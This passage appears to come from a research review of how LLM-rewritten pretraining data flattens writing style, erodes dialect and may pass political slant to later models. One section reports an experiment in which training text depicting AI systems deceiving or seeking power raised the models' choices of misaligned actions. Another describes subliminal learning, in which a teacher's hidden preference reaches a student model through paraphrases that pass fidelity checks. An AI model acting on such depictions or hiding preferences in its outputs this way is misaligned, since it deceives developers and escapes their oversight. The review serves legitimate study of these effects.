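Sourati and colleagues also tracked the variance month by month in Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts, and found that it fell in all three after ChatGPT's launch. The share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. These trends are weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, because other things changed during those years and the decline in the abstracts had begun before ChatGPT.

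Models from early 2026 still make texts more alike. In van Nuenen's study, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all moved 13 stylistic markers in the same direction. Contractions and first-person pronouns became rarer, words became longer, and commas became more frequent. Prompts to "rewrite" a text had about as large an effect as prompts to "improve" it. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by 32 percent.

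The models differed in how much they changed the stories' style. For each rewrite, van Nuenen looked for the original with the most similar style among all 300 stories. The match was correct for 14 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites but only 1 to 2 percent of the other two models', compared with 0.3 percent by chance. A developer could therefore reduce the loss by choosing a different rewriter, though most of GPT-5.4's rewrites were still matched to the wrong story.

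### Whose characteristics survive

Rewriting obscures some of an author's traits more than others. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from their original texts, then applied the classifiers to the rewrites. Accuracy fell for all six kinds of trait but stayed above chance, so the rewrites still contained traces of their authors.

One test used speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, half Republicans and half Democrats. After rewriting, the F1 score for guessing a speaker's party fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The classifiers labeled rewritten speeches as Democratic more often, including speeches by Republicans. Across the datasets, the rewrites also looked more often like the work of older people, men, and people with stronger moral concerns and less empathy.

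A speech can sound more like a Democrat's without arguing for anything different, so this does not measure stance. The speeches also span about 140 years, and the classifiers may have learned the vocabulary of particular periods as well as that of the parties. Still, homogenization could plausibly introduce slant by making text sound more like one party than the other.

The researchers then checked whether certain kinds of words still indicated an author's traits. Religious words were as good a sign as before that an author cared about purity, but the gap between men's and women's use of negative emotion words shrank by almost two thirds. Some of the reported losses are less convincing, because the researchers counted a link as lost once it was no longer statistically significant. For example, they counted the correlation between valuing loyalty and writing about friends as lost after it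 fell from 0.075 to 0.060.

### Essays that move in one direction

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* includes a study that directly compares human and model revisions of the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students drafted opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars. Each student received an expert's comments and wrote a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for five kinds of edit: a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completion and expansion.

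On a plot of the embeddings, the students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved essays farther and nearly all in the same direction, into a region that no human-written essay occupied. This happened even with minimal edits, though completing and expanding the essays caused the largest shifts. All the essays were about the same subject, so topic can't explain the result.

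The researchers report that the edited essays were less diverse, but the arrows on the plot are not enough to show it, because essays can all move in the same direction without losing variety. If a model moved every essay by the same distance in the same direction, the distances between the essays would stay the same. The essays become more alike only if the model moves them toward a common point.

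Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. Some of the experts' comments asked for changes to the content, which may have encouraged the models to go further. But the students, who had the same comments, typically changed their use of each part of speech by less than 5 percent.

Losing pronouns matters for political writing. In the Elm Court leaflet, "our rents" and "our children's bedroom walls" show that the writers live in the building. A rewriter that changes these to "rents" and "children's bedroom walls" keeps the facts but turns the writers' testimony into a report about other people.

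### More emotional words, calmer text

The same study found that the models made the essays more emotional. The researchers counted words using a standard list that links English words to emotions. Positive words increased by 37 to 54 percent and negative words by 24 to 38 percent. (The paper's introduction says that both roughly doubled, which doesn't match these figures.)

A 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus* by Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal seems to contradict this. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, the researchers had models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change and found that strongly positive and strongly negative tweets became more neutral. The same happened with Amazon reviews, and telling the models to preserve the sentiment did not prevent it.

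Both findings can be true, partly because the studies measured different things. The essay study counted positive and negative words separately, while a sentiment score usually reflects the balance between them. Suppose a model rewrites an angry text like this:

| | Positive words per 100 | Negative words per 100 | All emotional words | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 7 | 8 | −6 |
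| Rewrite | 5 | 8 | 13 | −3 |

The rewrite has more emotional words, but its balance of positive and negative words is closer to neutral. This can't be the whole explanation, because positive texts would move toward neutral only if they gained more negative words than positive ones, and the essays gained more positive ones.

Intensity could explain the rest. A word list counts "concerned" and "furious" once each. Many sentiment tools give more weight to strong words, and some respond to capital letters and exclamation marks. A rewriter that replaced "I'm FURIOUS!!!" with "I am deeply concerned about these distressing conditions" could increase the number of emotional words and still make the text calmer.

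Formal writing may also raise the share of emotional words even if the model adds none. Models tend to cut function words such as "the" and "of", so other words make up more of the text. In van Nuenen's stories, the share of function words fell by 8 percent and the share of emotional words rose by 14 percent. If function words originally made up half of each story, cutting them would by itself raise the share of emotional words by about 8 percent.

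The original texts also differed. A student's opinion piece is usually calmer than a tweet about climate change, so a model that moved both toward the same mildly emotional tone would make the first more emotional and the second less so. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Discourse* (2025) reports that models tend to be emotionally neutral when they write their own replies in climate discussions. Researchers could separate these explanations by applying both measures to both sets of texts.

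Counting emotional words is currently a poor way to check whether a rewriter has toned down political text. A version of the leaflet that describes "deeply troubling conditions that threaten vulnerable families" might score as more emotional than the original, even though much of the anger would be gone.

### Variety in rewritten pretraining data

Most of these studies simulate a person using a writing assistant. Nguyen and colleagues measured variety in actual pretraining data, comparing REWIRE's rewrites with web pages and with synthetic text from Nemotron-CC (Wikipedia-style paraphrases, question-and-answer pairs and extracted knowledge). In samples with the same number of tokens, the web pages had the largest number of distinct word pairs, and REWIRE's rewrites came second, slightly ahead of all three kinds of Nemotron-CC text. In samples with the same number of documents, REWIRE's rewrites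 and the Wikipedia-style paraphrases were about equally varied.

The web pages in this comparison had passed a strict quality filter. If the filter removed the more unusual writing, the comparison understates how much less varied the rewrites are than the web as a whole.

The researchers also plotted the embeddings of 1,000 documents of each kind. The Wikipedia-style paraphrases mostly formed a separate cluster, which is consistent with the prompt giving them a common style. But Su and colleagues had applied that prompt to lower-quality pages, and the web pages on the plot were high-quality, so some of the gap may come from the source pages. A separate cluster can also contain varied text. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that combining different kinds of text could increase a corpus's overall coverage.

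A rewriter can preserve meaning well without preserving style. On average, the Wikipedia-style paraphrases were closer in meaning to their originals than REWIRE's rewrites, but they did not have a greater number of distinct word pairs. A developer who chose the rewriter that best preserved meaning might therefore get a more uniform corpus.

Niklaus and colleagues found that rewriters differ greatly in how repetitive their output is. They examined 10,000 texts per rewriter, all from a prompt that turns web pages into math problems. Of Qwen 3's texts, 7,619 began with "Problem:". The texts from SmolLM2, a small Hugging Face model, had 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, all of Qwen 3's texts included both a problem and a solution, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's had a complete solution.

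Students trained on SmolLM2's text nonetheless did better on benchmarks, averaging 16.6 across four formats, compared with 14.5 for students trained on Qwen 3's text. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call template collapse, in which rewrites become so uniform that a student learns less from them. They conclude that diversity matters more than following the format exactly.

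The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The correlation between rigid formatting and benchmark performance was −0.29, which would explain only about 8 percent of the variation. According to the paper, SmolLM2's training had also included rewriting tasks, which could explain its success even if diversity played no part. Texts that share a heading such as "Problem:" can also still be very different from one another.

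Niklaus and colleagues' results on mixing are more consistent. For all four formats, students did better when half of their training text was original web text. The average score rose most for tutorials, from 12.3 to 14.3, and barely rose for math problems. Most of the improvement was on tests of everyday language and common sense, and the researchers think that rewriters fail to reproduce the web's linguistic variety.

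### Do more formats restore variety?

Developers can respond to the problem of uniform text by using many formats. If some pages become tutorials and others become dialogues, tables or lists of questions, the corpus as a whole need not sound the same. This works for some kinds of variety, but the total can be misleading. For any numerical feature of style,

total variance = average variance within formats + variance between the formats' averages.

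Suppose the original pages have a variance of 10. After rewriting, the variance within each format is 4, and the variance between the formats' averages is 8. The total variance rises to 12, although two tutorials are now, on average, much more alike than two original pages were.

Format variety also replaces one kind of difference with another. On the web, the form of a text says something about its author, since preachers write sermons and unions write leaflets. A pipeline that picks formats at random, as SafeWeb's does, breaks this connection. Here is the Elm Court leaflet in two of the formats that Niklaus and colleagues tested (both versions are invented):

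> **Why do some tenants object to the rent increase?** Rents have risen 30 percent in two years, and some bedrooms have mould.

> **Problem:** Two years ago, a flat at Elm Court cost 1,000 a month. The rent has since risen by 30 percent. What is the rent now? **Solution:** 1,000 × 1.3 = 1,300.

The two texts have little in common, so they would raise almost any measure of variety. But neither keeps the tenants' voice, and the math problem could just as well have come from the owners' accounts.

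Some prompts might preserve more of the author's voice than a request for a table would. REWIRE's prompt tells the model to write from the original author's point of view, and one of BeyondWeb's prompts asks for a continuation in the style of the page. But van Nuenen's results suggest that asking for the author's voice solves only part of the problem. That request did more to stop the models from adding flourishes than to stop them from deleting first-person pronouns.

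Developers who choose formats by benchmark scores have little reason to use such prompts. The four formats that Niklaus and colleagues introduced all beat the best web corpus in their tests, and all four are teaching formats: math problems, tables, lists of frequently asked questions and tutorials. None of the 12 benchmarks tests whether a model knows what a good sermon sounds like.

Mixing in original pages does more to preserve voice, since those pages are unchanged. But a pipeline like REWIRE keeps only the originals that pass a quality filter, and most of its rewrites come from pages that failed it. People whose writing the filter rates poorly would then appear in the corpus mainly in the rewriter's words.

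Some research on human writers is more encouraging. *Writing in Symbiosis* (Doshi and Li, 2025) challenges the idea that creative writing is becoming uniform and describes diverse patterns in how writers have adapted to AI. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) reports that when people revised a model's drafts, a step that pretraining pipelines lack, the results were more varied than the drafts but still more alike than texts people wrote without help.

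*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that rewriting research abstracts with a model weakened the traces of their authors' native languages. The paper treats this result as an upper limit on the effect in everyday use, because many authors don't use a model or use one for only a few passages. A pretraining pipeline is much closer to the experiment, since it often applies one model to whole documents.

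### Dialect, sermons and satire

Dialect is especially vulnerable because a model can mistake it for bad writing. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes how models could erase it. Models learn mostly from standard varieties of a language, so they tend to replace regional words and grammar with standard ones. They also standardize spelling, which in many dialects reflects pronunciation or identity. If later models train on this text, the rarest forms could disappear first.

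In Arabic, formal writing uses Modern Standard Arabic, while everyday speech uses regional dialects that have no single agreed spelling. A writer from the Gulf might write *chinna*, which a common spelling convention would change to *kinna*. A reader could then no longer tell from the text how the writer pronounces the word. A model instructed to rewrite the passage in clear, high-quality Arabic might go further and turn all of it into Modern Standard Arabic.

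Zaghouani offers a framework and guidelines, not an experiment, so the paper can't show how often rewriters do this. It cites earlier research in which hate-speech detectors disproportionately flagged features of dialect as toxic. A pipeline that rewrites whatever its classifiers flag could therefore select more dialect for rewriting and then standardize it.

Measures of a whole corpus would probably not detect the loss of a rare dialect, because a dialect that made up a thousandth of the text could vanish with hardly any effect on the number of distinct word pairs. Zaghouani recommends that researchers work with a dialect's speakers to list its characteristic words, spellings and grammatical forms, and then track how often they occur. The same method could work for the phrases and rhythms of a religious or political tradition.

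Making informal text formal can also change its meaning. In *Identifying Public Response Topics*, models rephrased the public's replies to Covid-19 tweets from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention so that the replies resembled the agency's own style. This made the replies easier to sort by topic. But raters found that turning colloquial replies into formal ones preserved the meaning less well than general rephrasing did, and the researchers recommend reading the originals too when sarcasm, distrust or anger matters.

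The studies discussed here cover short fiction, local news, research abstracts, speeches in Congress, students' essays, Facebook posts, tweets, product reviews, personal stories and oral histories. Speeches in Congress and opinion pieces come closest to political polemic, but the studies measured the speakers' traits and the essays' wording, not whether the rhetoric was still effective. None tested sermons, manifestos or satire as a genre, though the misread jokes in the tweet experiment are a reason to worry about satire.

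Van Nuenen's results suggest that rewriting affects some traditions more than others. Contractions fell most in transcribed oral histories, about half as much in Reddit posts, and hardly at all in a set of more formal written recollections. A rewriter that treated all pages alike would therefore change spoken testimony more than a prepared statement. If one side of a dispute argues mainly through personal stories and the other through reports, the corpus would better preserve how the second side argues.

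## Training experiments on whether slant reaches the next model

A rewriter's slant could reach the next model in two ways. The content of the rewrites may favor one side, as when a rewrite drops the demands of the Elm Court tenants but keeps those of the owners. Or the rewrites may preserve the content but pass on one of the rewriter's traits through its choice of words.

Several experiments show that models pick up slant from the content they train on, although none of them used a corpus that a model had rewritten. Slant can also transfer through wording alone, but under narrower conditions that ordinary pretraining probably doesn't meet.

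### Further training on partisan text

In an early test, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) continued the pretraining of two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each time on one of six corpora of similar size. Three contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news, and three contained posts from left-leaning, right-leaning or non-political Reddit forums.

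The researchers then gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces an economic score (left to right) and a social score (liberal to conservative), each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can only fill in blanks, so they gave it the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote replies, which a classifier sorted into agreement and disagreement.

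The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest reported shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. The Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, and the news corpora by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

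Feng and colleagues also trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The partisan versions had similar overall accuracy on hate speech but made different mistakes. On hate speech against Black people, the two left-leaning versions scored about 90 and the right-leaning ones 88 to 89. The right-leaning versions did slightly better on hate speech against white people. Both groups were stricter about misinformation from media with the opposite political leaning.

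Most of the differences in hate-speech detection are only a point or two, and some don't fit the pattern. For example, the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst at detecting hate speech against men. The result still matters for rewriting because a developer could use a similar model to choose which pages to rewrite.

The experiment also differs from corpus rewriting in two ways that probably make the effect larger. Each partisan corpus had the same political slant throughout, and the models were trained on it last.

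### Comparing models' opinions with their training data

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compares the opinions of existing models with the text they learned from. It covers OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose training data is public and doesn't overlap.

The researchers sampled documents from each dataset and had language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, labeled documents as supporting or opposing eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. If s documents support a policy and o oppose it, the dataset's stance is

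(s − o) ÷ (s + o),

which ranges from −1 to 1. For example, a dataset with 60 documents for a policy and 40 against would have a stance of 0.2. To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement in varied wordings.

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The left-to-right ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 in the pretraining data. In the two post-training datasets, both from OLMo 3, it was 4.46 and 6.28, although a smaller share of those documents was political.

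The stances of models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before post-training. Pythia had the weakest correlation, at 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Each correlation is based on only eight policies, and the pretraining datasets are so similar (their stances have an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's opinions would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own. The paper acknowledges that its correlations don't show that changing the data would change the model.

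In OLMo 3's main pretraining data, 3.84 percent of the sampled documents lean left and 2.17 percent lean right, a ratio of 1.77. If a rewriter neutralized a tenth of the right-leaning documents and none of the left-leaning ones, the ratio would rise to 1.97. The rewriter would be clearly politically biased, but the ratio would still be within the range found in corpora developers already use. The rewriter's effect on a finished model could be hard to detect.

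### News that a government scripted

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested the effect of political text more directly. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had been trained on very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version trained on newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted. Another trained on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, and a third on general web pages.

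All three versions then went through the same instruction training in English. The researchers asked them 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to the government than the answer from a model without the extra pretraining.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80 percent of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but less often. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model without extra pretraining answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

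The comparison between scripted and unscripted news most closely resembles rewriting. Both sets came from state-controlled media and covered similar events, so much of the difference probably came from how the articles told the story. A rewriter can also change how a page tells its story.

The 80 percent measures how often the answers were more favorable, not how much more favorable they were. The model also read the Chinese documents shortly before the test, which probably made the effect stronger than it would be in ordinary pretraining. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They replicated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and describe it as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as a copy of commercial training.

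The paper also gives a reason to rewrite propaganda. In CulturaX, a public training dataset, 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents shared long passages with text the state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the text. Left unchanged, such pages pass on the government's slant, but rewriting them helps only if the rewriter recognizes it.

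### Models pretrained from scratch

Both of these experiments started with a finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They tested whether a model trained on text about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power becomes more likely to do the same.

The researchers trained each model on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, amounting to about 1 percent of that total. One set of documents depicted an AI system behaving well in a high-stakes situation, and the other depicted it behaving badly. For another model, they removed most discussion of AI from the training data.

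The test described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own goals against those of its developers. The synthetic documents covered situations from about two thirds of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the rest, to see whether any effect would generalize. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

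| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then had the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse replies, which reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. The safety benefit of SafeWeb's rewrites also survived later training.

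But the direction of an effect can change after post-training. The model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in post-training. If political text worked the same way, a developer couldn't assume that a leftward slant in the corpus would produce a more left-wing assistant.

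Adding the documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 15.2 percent when the documents were added only at the end and 13.2 percent when they were added throughout.

This experiment is good evidence that a small share of the pretraining text can still affect a model after post-training. However, the researchers wrote thousands of documents for each matching question, all pointing the same way, whereas a rewriter's slant would be spread over many subjects and would usually change only part of each page. The experiment also had only one training run per condition and tested behavior unrelated to party politics.

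### The case that post-training creates the bias

Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that geopolitical bias comes from post-training. They compared seven base models, which had only gone through pretraining, with the chat versions the same companies made from them.

Bladon and Bent gave the models short stories about conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down another country's military aircraft that has entered its airspace. Each model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' roles and order, so that a habit of choosing the first answer wouldn't look like bias. They based the main results on 31 of their 79 stories. For those 31, the two questions usually gave consistent results.

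If A is China and B is the other country, the score is

log P(A) − log P(B).

A score of 0 is neutral, and a score of 1 means that the model favors China by odds of about 2.7 to 1.

The clearest case was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The base model scored −0.15, which was not significantly different from neutral. The chat model scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor. According to Bladon and Bent, Qwen's pretraining text was mostly Chinese, so the base model's score is strong evidence that Chinese text alone is not enough to make a model favor China on such questions.

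The other companies' models provide weaker evidence. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect from its maker's nationality. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved in its favor, though only Qwen ended up clearly favoring it. Six out of seven could easily be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032.

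The base models may also be less neutral than they look. Bladon and Bent treat Zhipu's GLM separately because its base version behaved unusually. The other base models all leaned slightly against China, with scores between −0.73 (odds of about 2 to 1) and −0.15. The French model Mistral gave the two permitted answers almost no probability, so its base score is very weak evidence. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models could have biases that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal.

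That could explain why Waight and colleagues found an effect of pretraining text. They gave their models instruction training before asking open questions, which may have revealed what the models had learned from the Chinese articles. The questions also differed, and a model could praise China's institutions without taking China's side in a dispute over airspace.

Whether a pretraining slant survives may depend on what post-training covers. Waight and colleagues used general instruction training, and Tice and colleagues used safety examples that were mostly about risks other than the ones they tested. Neither experiment shows what would happen if post-training addressed the same subject as the slanted text. Bladon and Bent's results suggest that post-training could have a larger effect than pretraining in that case. But people are unlikely to write post-training examples for every local dispute,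 so a slant about rent strikes might survive even if post-training removed one about China.

### A preference carried by faithful paraphrases

In all of these experiments, a reader could find the slant in the training text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a model can pass on a preference without changing what a text says.

They built on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a student, a copy of the same model, on those numbers. The student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before the training.

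Gisler and colleagues used paraphrases in place of numbers:

1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify objects.
2. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, received a prompt that it loved a particular animal and thought about it all the time. It paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning.
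3. GPT-4o-mini scored how faithful each paraphrase was, from 0 to 1. The researchers discarded everything that scored 0.95 or below, along with refusals, comments on the task and any paraphrase that contained a word related to the animal.
4. The student, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 of the remaining pairs of prompts and paraphrases.
5. The student answered 50 questions about its favorite animal, 200 times each.

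For comparison, the researchers trained another student on paraphrases from a teacher that had no prompt about animals. This controls for any effect of the sentences, the filters or the training. The table shows how much more often the first student chose its teacher's favorite animal than the second did.

| Teacher's favorite | Increase, unrelated sentences | Increase, sentences against the animal |
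|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

The right-hand column shows the more surprising result. The teacher paraphrased statements such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures," and a student trained on 10,000 of these insults learned to like dolphins.

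The result doesn't seem to come from the teacher softening the insults. When GPT-5-mini rechecked a sample of the paraphrases that had passed the first check, it rejected only 1 to 2 percent. Among those rejected, the researchers found seven that softened or reversed an insult to dolphins, or 0.3 percent of the accepted sample, and two that did so for eagles. Reading about dolphins repeatedly doesn't explain the result either, because a student trained on the same insults, paraphrased by the teacher when it had no favorite animal, showed no significant change. Some doubt remains because models did most of the checking, and no human raters systematically assessed the paraphrases' fidelity.

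Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences, and only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. If the effect also occurred with politics, a rewriter that favored landlords could paraphrase a tenants' leaflet faithfully, including its demands, and the next model would still come to favor landlords without fidelity checks catching the problem.

The training was also very different from pretraining. The student started as a copy of the teacher and was trained on each original sentence next to its paraphrase. It went through the 10,000 pairs ten times and saw versions of the same sentence about 100 times. A model in pretraining normally sees only the rewrite, often only once or a few times.

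### How wording could carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its activations, and updates them layer by layer. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations can change what the model writes, for example by making it more likely to mention cats. Researchers call this fixed list a steering vector because it shifts the activations in a particular direction.

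Blank and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like a steering vector. They calculated two vectors, where h stands for the model's activations and the average is over many inputs:

v(teacher) = average of [h with the cat prompt − h with a neutral prompt]

v(student) = average of [h after training − h before training]

The two vectors pointed in similar directions, which suggests that the student had learned to imitate the effect of the prompt. To test this, the researchers removed v(teacher) from the teacher's activations while it wrote the training data. The student then hardly acquired the preference, even though the teacher still had its cat prompt. When they removed the prompt and added the vector, the student did acquire the preference. Undoing the change along v(student) in the trained student removed more than half of the effect.

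The vector slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including text that has nothing to do with cats. A student that begins as the same model can predict this text better by learning a similar vector, which also gives it a preference for cats. The paper therefore calls the process distillation, the usual term for training one model to imitate another.

The same preference corresponds to a different vector in a model other than the teacher, so learning that vector doesn't help the model much in predicting the teacher's text. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen and OLMo and found that the vectors reliably helped each model predict its own text, but not the other's.

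The theory also explains why students pick up preferences for some animals more readily than for others. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and students didn't pick up those preferences either. Most experiments used number sequences, but the researchers report that the explanation also holds for code and paraphrases.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, partly disagree with Blank and colleagues. When they gave the teacher its preference by adding a steering vector, the student learned to imitate that vector. When they used a prompt instead, the student acquired the preference just as well but didn't learn to imitate the vector. The conflict may arise partly because the two papers calculated their vectors differently. Hadley and Gultepe used requests such as "Tell me about cats", while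 Blank and colleagues used the prompt that gave the teacher its preference. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's data, which is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' results.

The researchers think the preference travels through accidental connections in a model's weights, such as a meaningless link between owls and certain numbers. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. The noise made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, whereas it should have weakened the transfer if the connections were meaningful.

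Both explanations imply that teacher and student must be very similar internally. In ordinary pretraining, the student starts with random weights rather than the rewriter's. SafeWeb's rewriter has 8 billion parameters and the models trained on its text have 1.7 billion, so they can't have started as copies of it. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only when they trained with LoRA, and not when they updated all the weights, which is what pretraining does.

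A new model is therefore unlikely to acquire a rewriting model's political slant through wording alone. The risk is greater if a developer further trains a model on text that the same model rewrote.

### What a decisive experiment would compare

A decisive experiment would train several models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their political pages:

| Political pages in the corpus | What the comparison would show |
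|---|---|
| Originals | The starting point for the other comparisons |
| Rewrites from an ordinary paraphrasing prompt | The effect of rewriting itself |
| Rewrites from the same prompt plus an instruction to remove propaganda | The effect of the instruction |
| Rewrites slanted left on purpose, and others slanted right | Whether the test can detect a slant of known size |

Without the deliberately slanted versions, a result of no difference would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that slant doesn't reach the student or that the test is too insensitive to detect it. The researchers would also need to measure stance in the pages before and after rewriting, and to keep the number of tokens the same, since rewriters tend to shorten text.

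For each topic, the main result would be

average stance of students trained on rewrites − average stance of students trained on originals.

This difference would have to be larger than the differences between students trained on the same text from different random starting weights. Multiple-choice questions wouldn't be enough, so the researchers could also have each student write a leaflet for the tenants of Elm Court and a statement for the owners. People who don't know which student wrote each text could then compare the quality.

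To settle the dispute about post-training, researchers would post-train each student twice, starting from the same base model each time. One version would contain no politics, and the other would include ordinary training on how to discuss contested issues. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses a design similar to the first, training models on text about compassion toward animals and then on conventional data about other subjects. If the slant survived only the version without politics, developers could probably correct it in post-training, at least on the issues they thought of.

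Testing the wording route would take a separate comparison. The same rewriter could paraphrase non-political pages twice, prompted once to hold left-wing views and once to hold right-wing views, and strict filters would remove any visible difference. One pair of student models would start as copies of the rewriter and another pair from random weights. Current theories predict a political difference only between the copies, and perhaps not even there if training updates all the weights.

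The computing time required is probably one reason nobody has published such an experiment. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours of computing time on H100s, which are high-end AI chips. The table above has five kinds of corpus, so three runs of each would take about 300,000 hours. A pilot could change just the last billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text, but it might exaggerate the effect. Tice and colleagues found that documents added late in pretraining changed their base models more than documents spread throughout.

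## Mathematical models of repeated and shared rewriting

A rewriter with a small slant could have a large effect if language models rewrite the same text repeatedly, or if many models learn from the same rewrites. Nobody has measured either effect in a pretraining corpus. Simple mathematical models can show how large the effects would be under stated assumptions.

### A linear rule for rewriting

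*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, which contains the experiment on edited posts, also gives a simple rule for how a model shifts stance:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

Here x is the stance of the original, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and f(x) is the stance of the rewrite. The neutral point v is the stance that the rewriter leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the original stance that remains after rewriting.

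The neutral point need not be in the middle of the scale. If v = 0.70 and m = 0.8, a text at 0.20 moves to 0.30, and a text at 0.80 moves to 0.78. The rewriter moderates both, but it moves the text on the opposite side of the scale from its neutral point five times as far.

Tsirtsis and colleagues use this rule to model posts on a social network. The calculations below apply it to a corpus, a step they did not take.

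Suppose the documents on some topic have an average stance of μ. If a developer rewrites a random fraction p of them once, the average moves by

p(1 − m)(v − μ).

If the developer rewrites all of them k times, the results are

new average = mᵏμ + (1 − mᵏ)v

new standard deviation = mᵏ × old standard deviation.

Imagine a corpus whose documents about rent freezes have an average stance of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The rewriter again has v = 0.70 and m = 0.8. (These values are invented.)

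| What the developer does | Average stance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the originals | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Rewrites a random half once | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Rewrites everything once | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Rewrites everything five times | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Rewrites everything five times, then adds an equal number of originals | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The corpus is slightly against rent freezes after one rewriting pass, but after five it is in favor and has lost about two thirds of its spread. Adding back the original texts halves the shift and restores most of the spread, although the rewrites are still just as uniform.

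If the neutral point were 0.40, the standard deviation would shrink just as much but the average wouldn't move, so the rewriter would make the corpus more uniform without slanting it.

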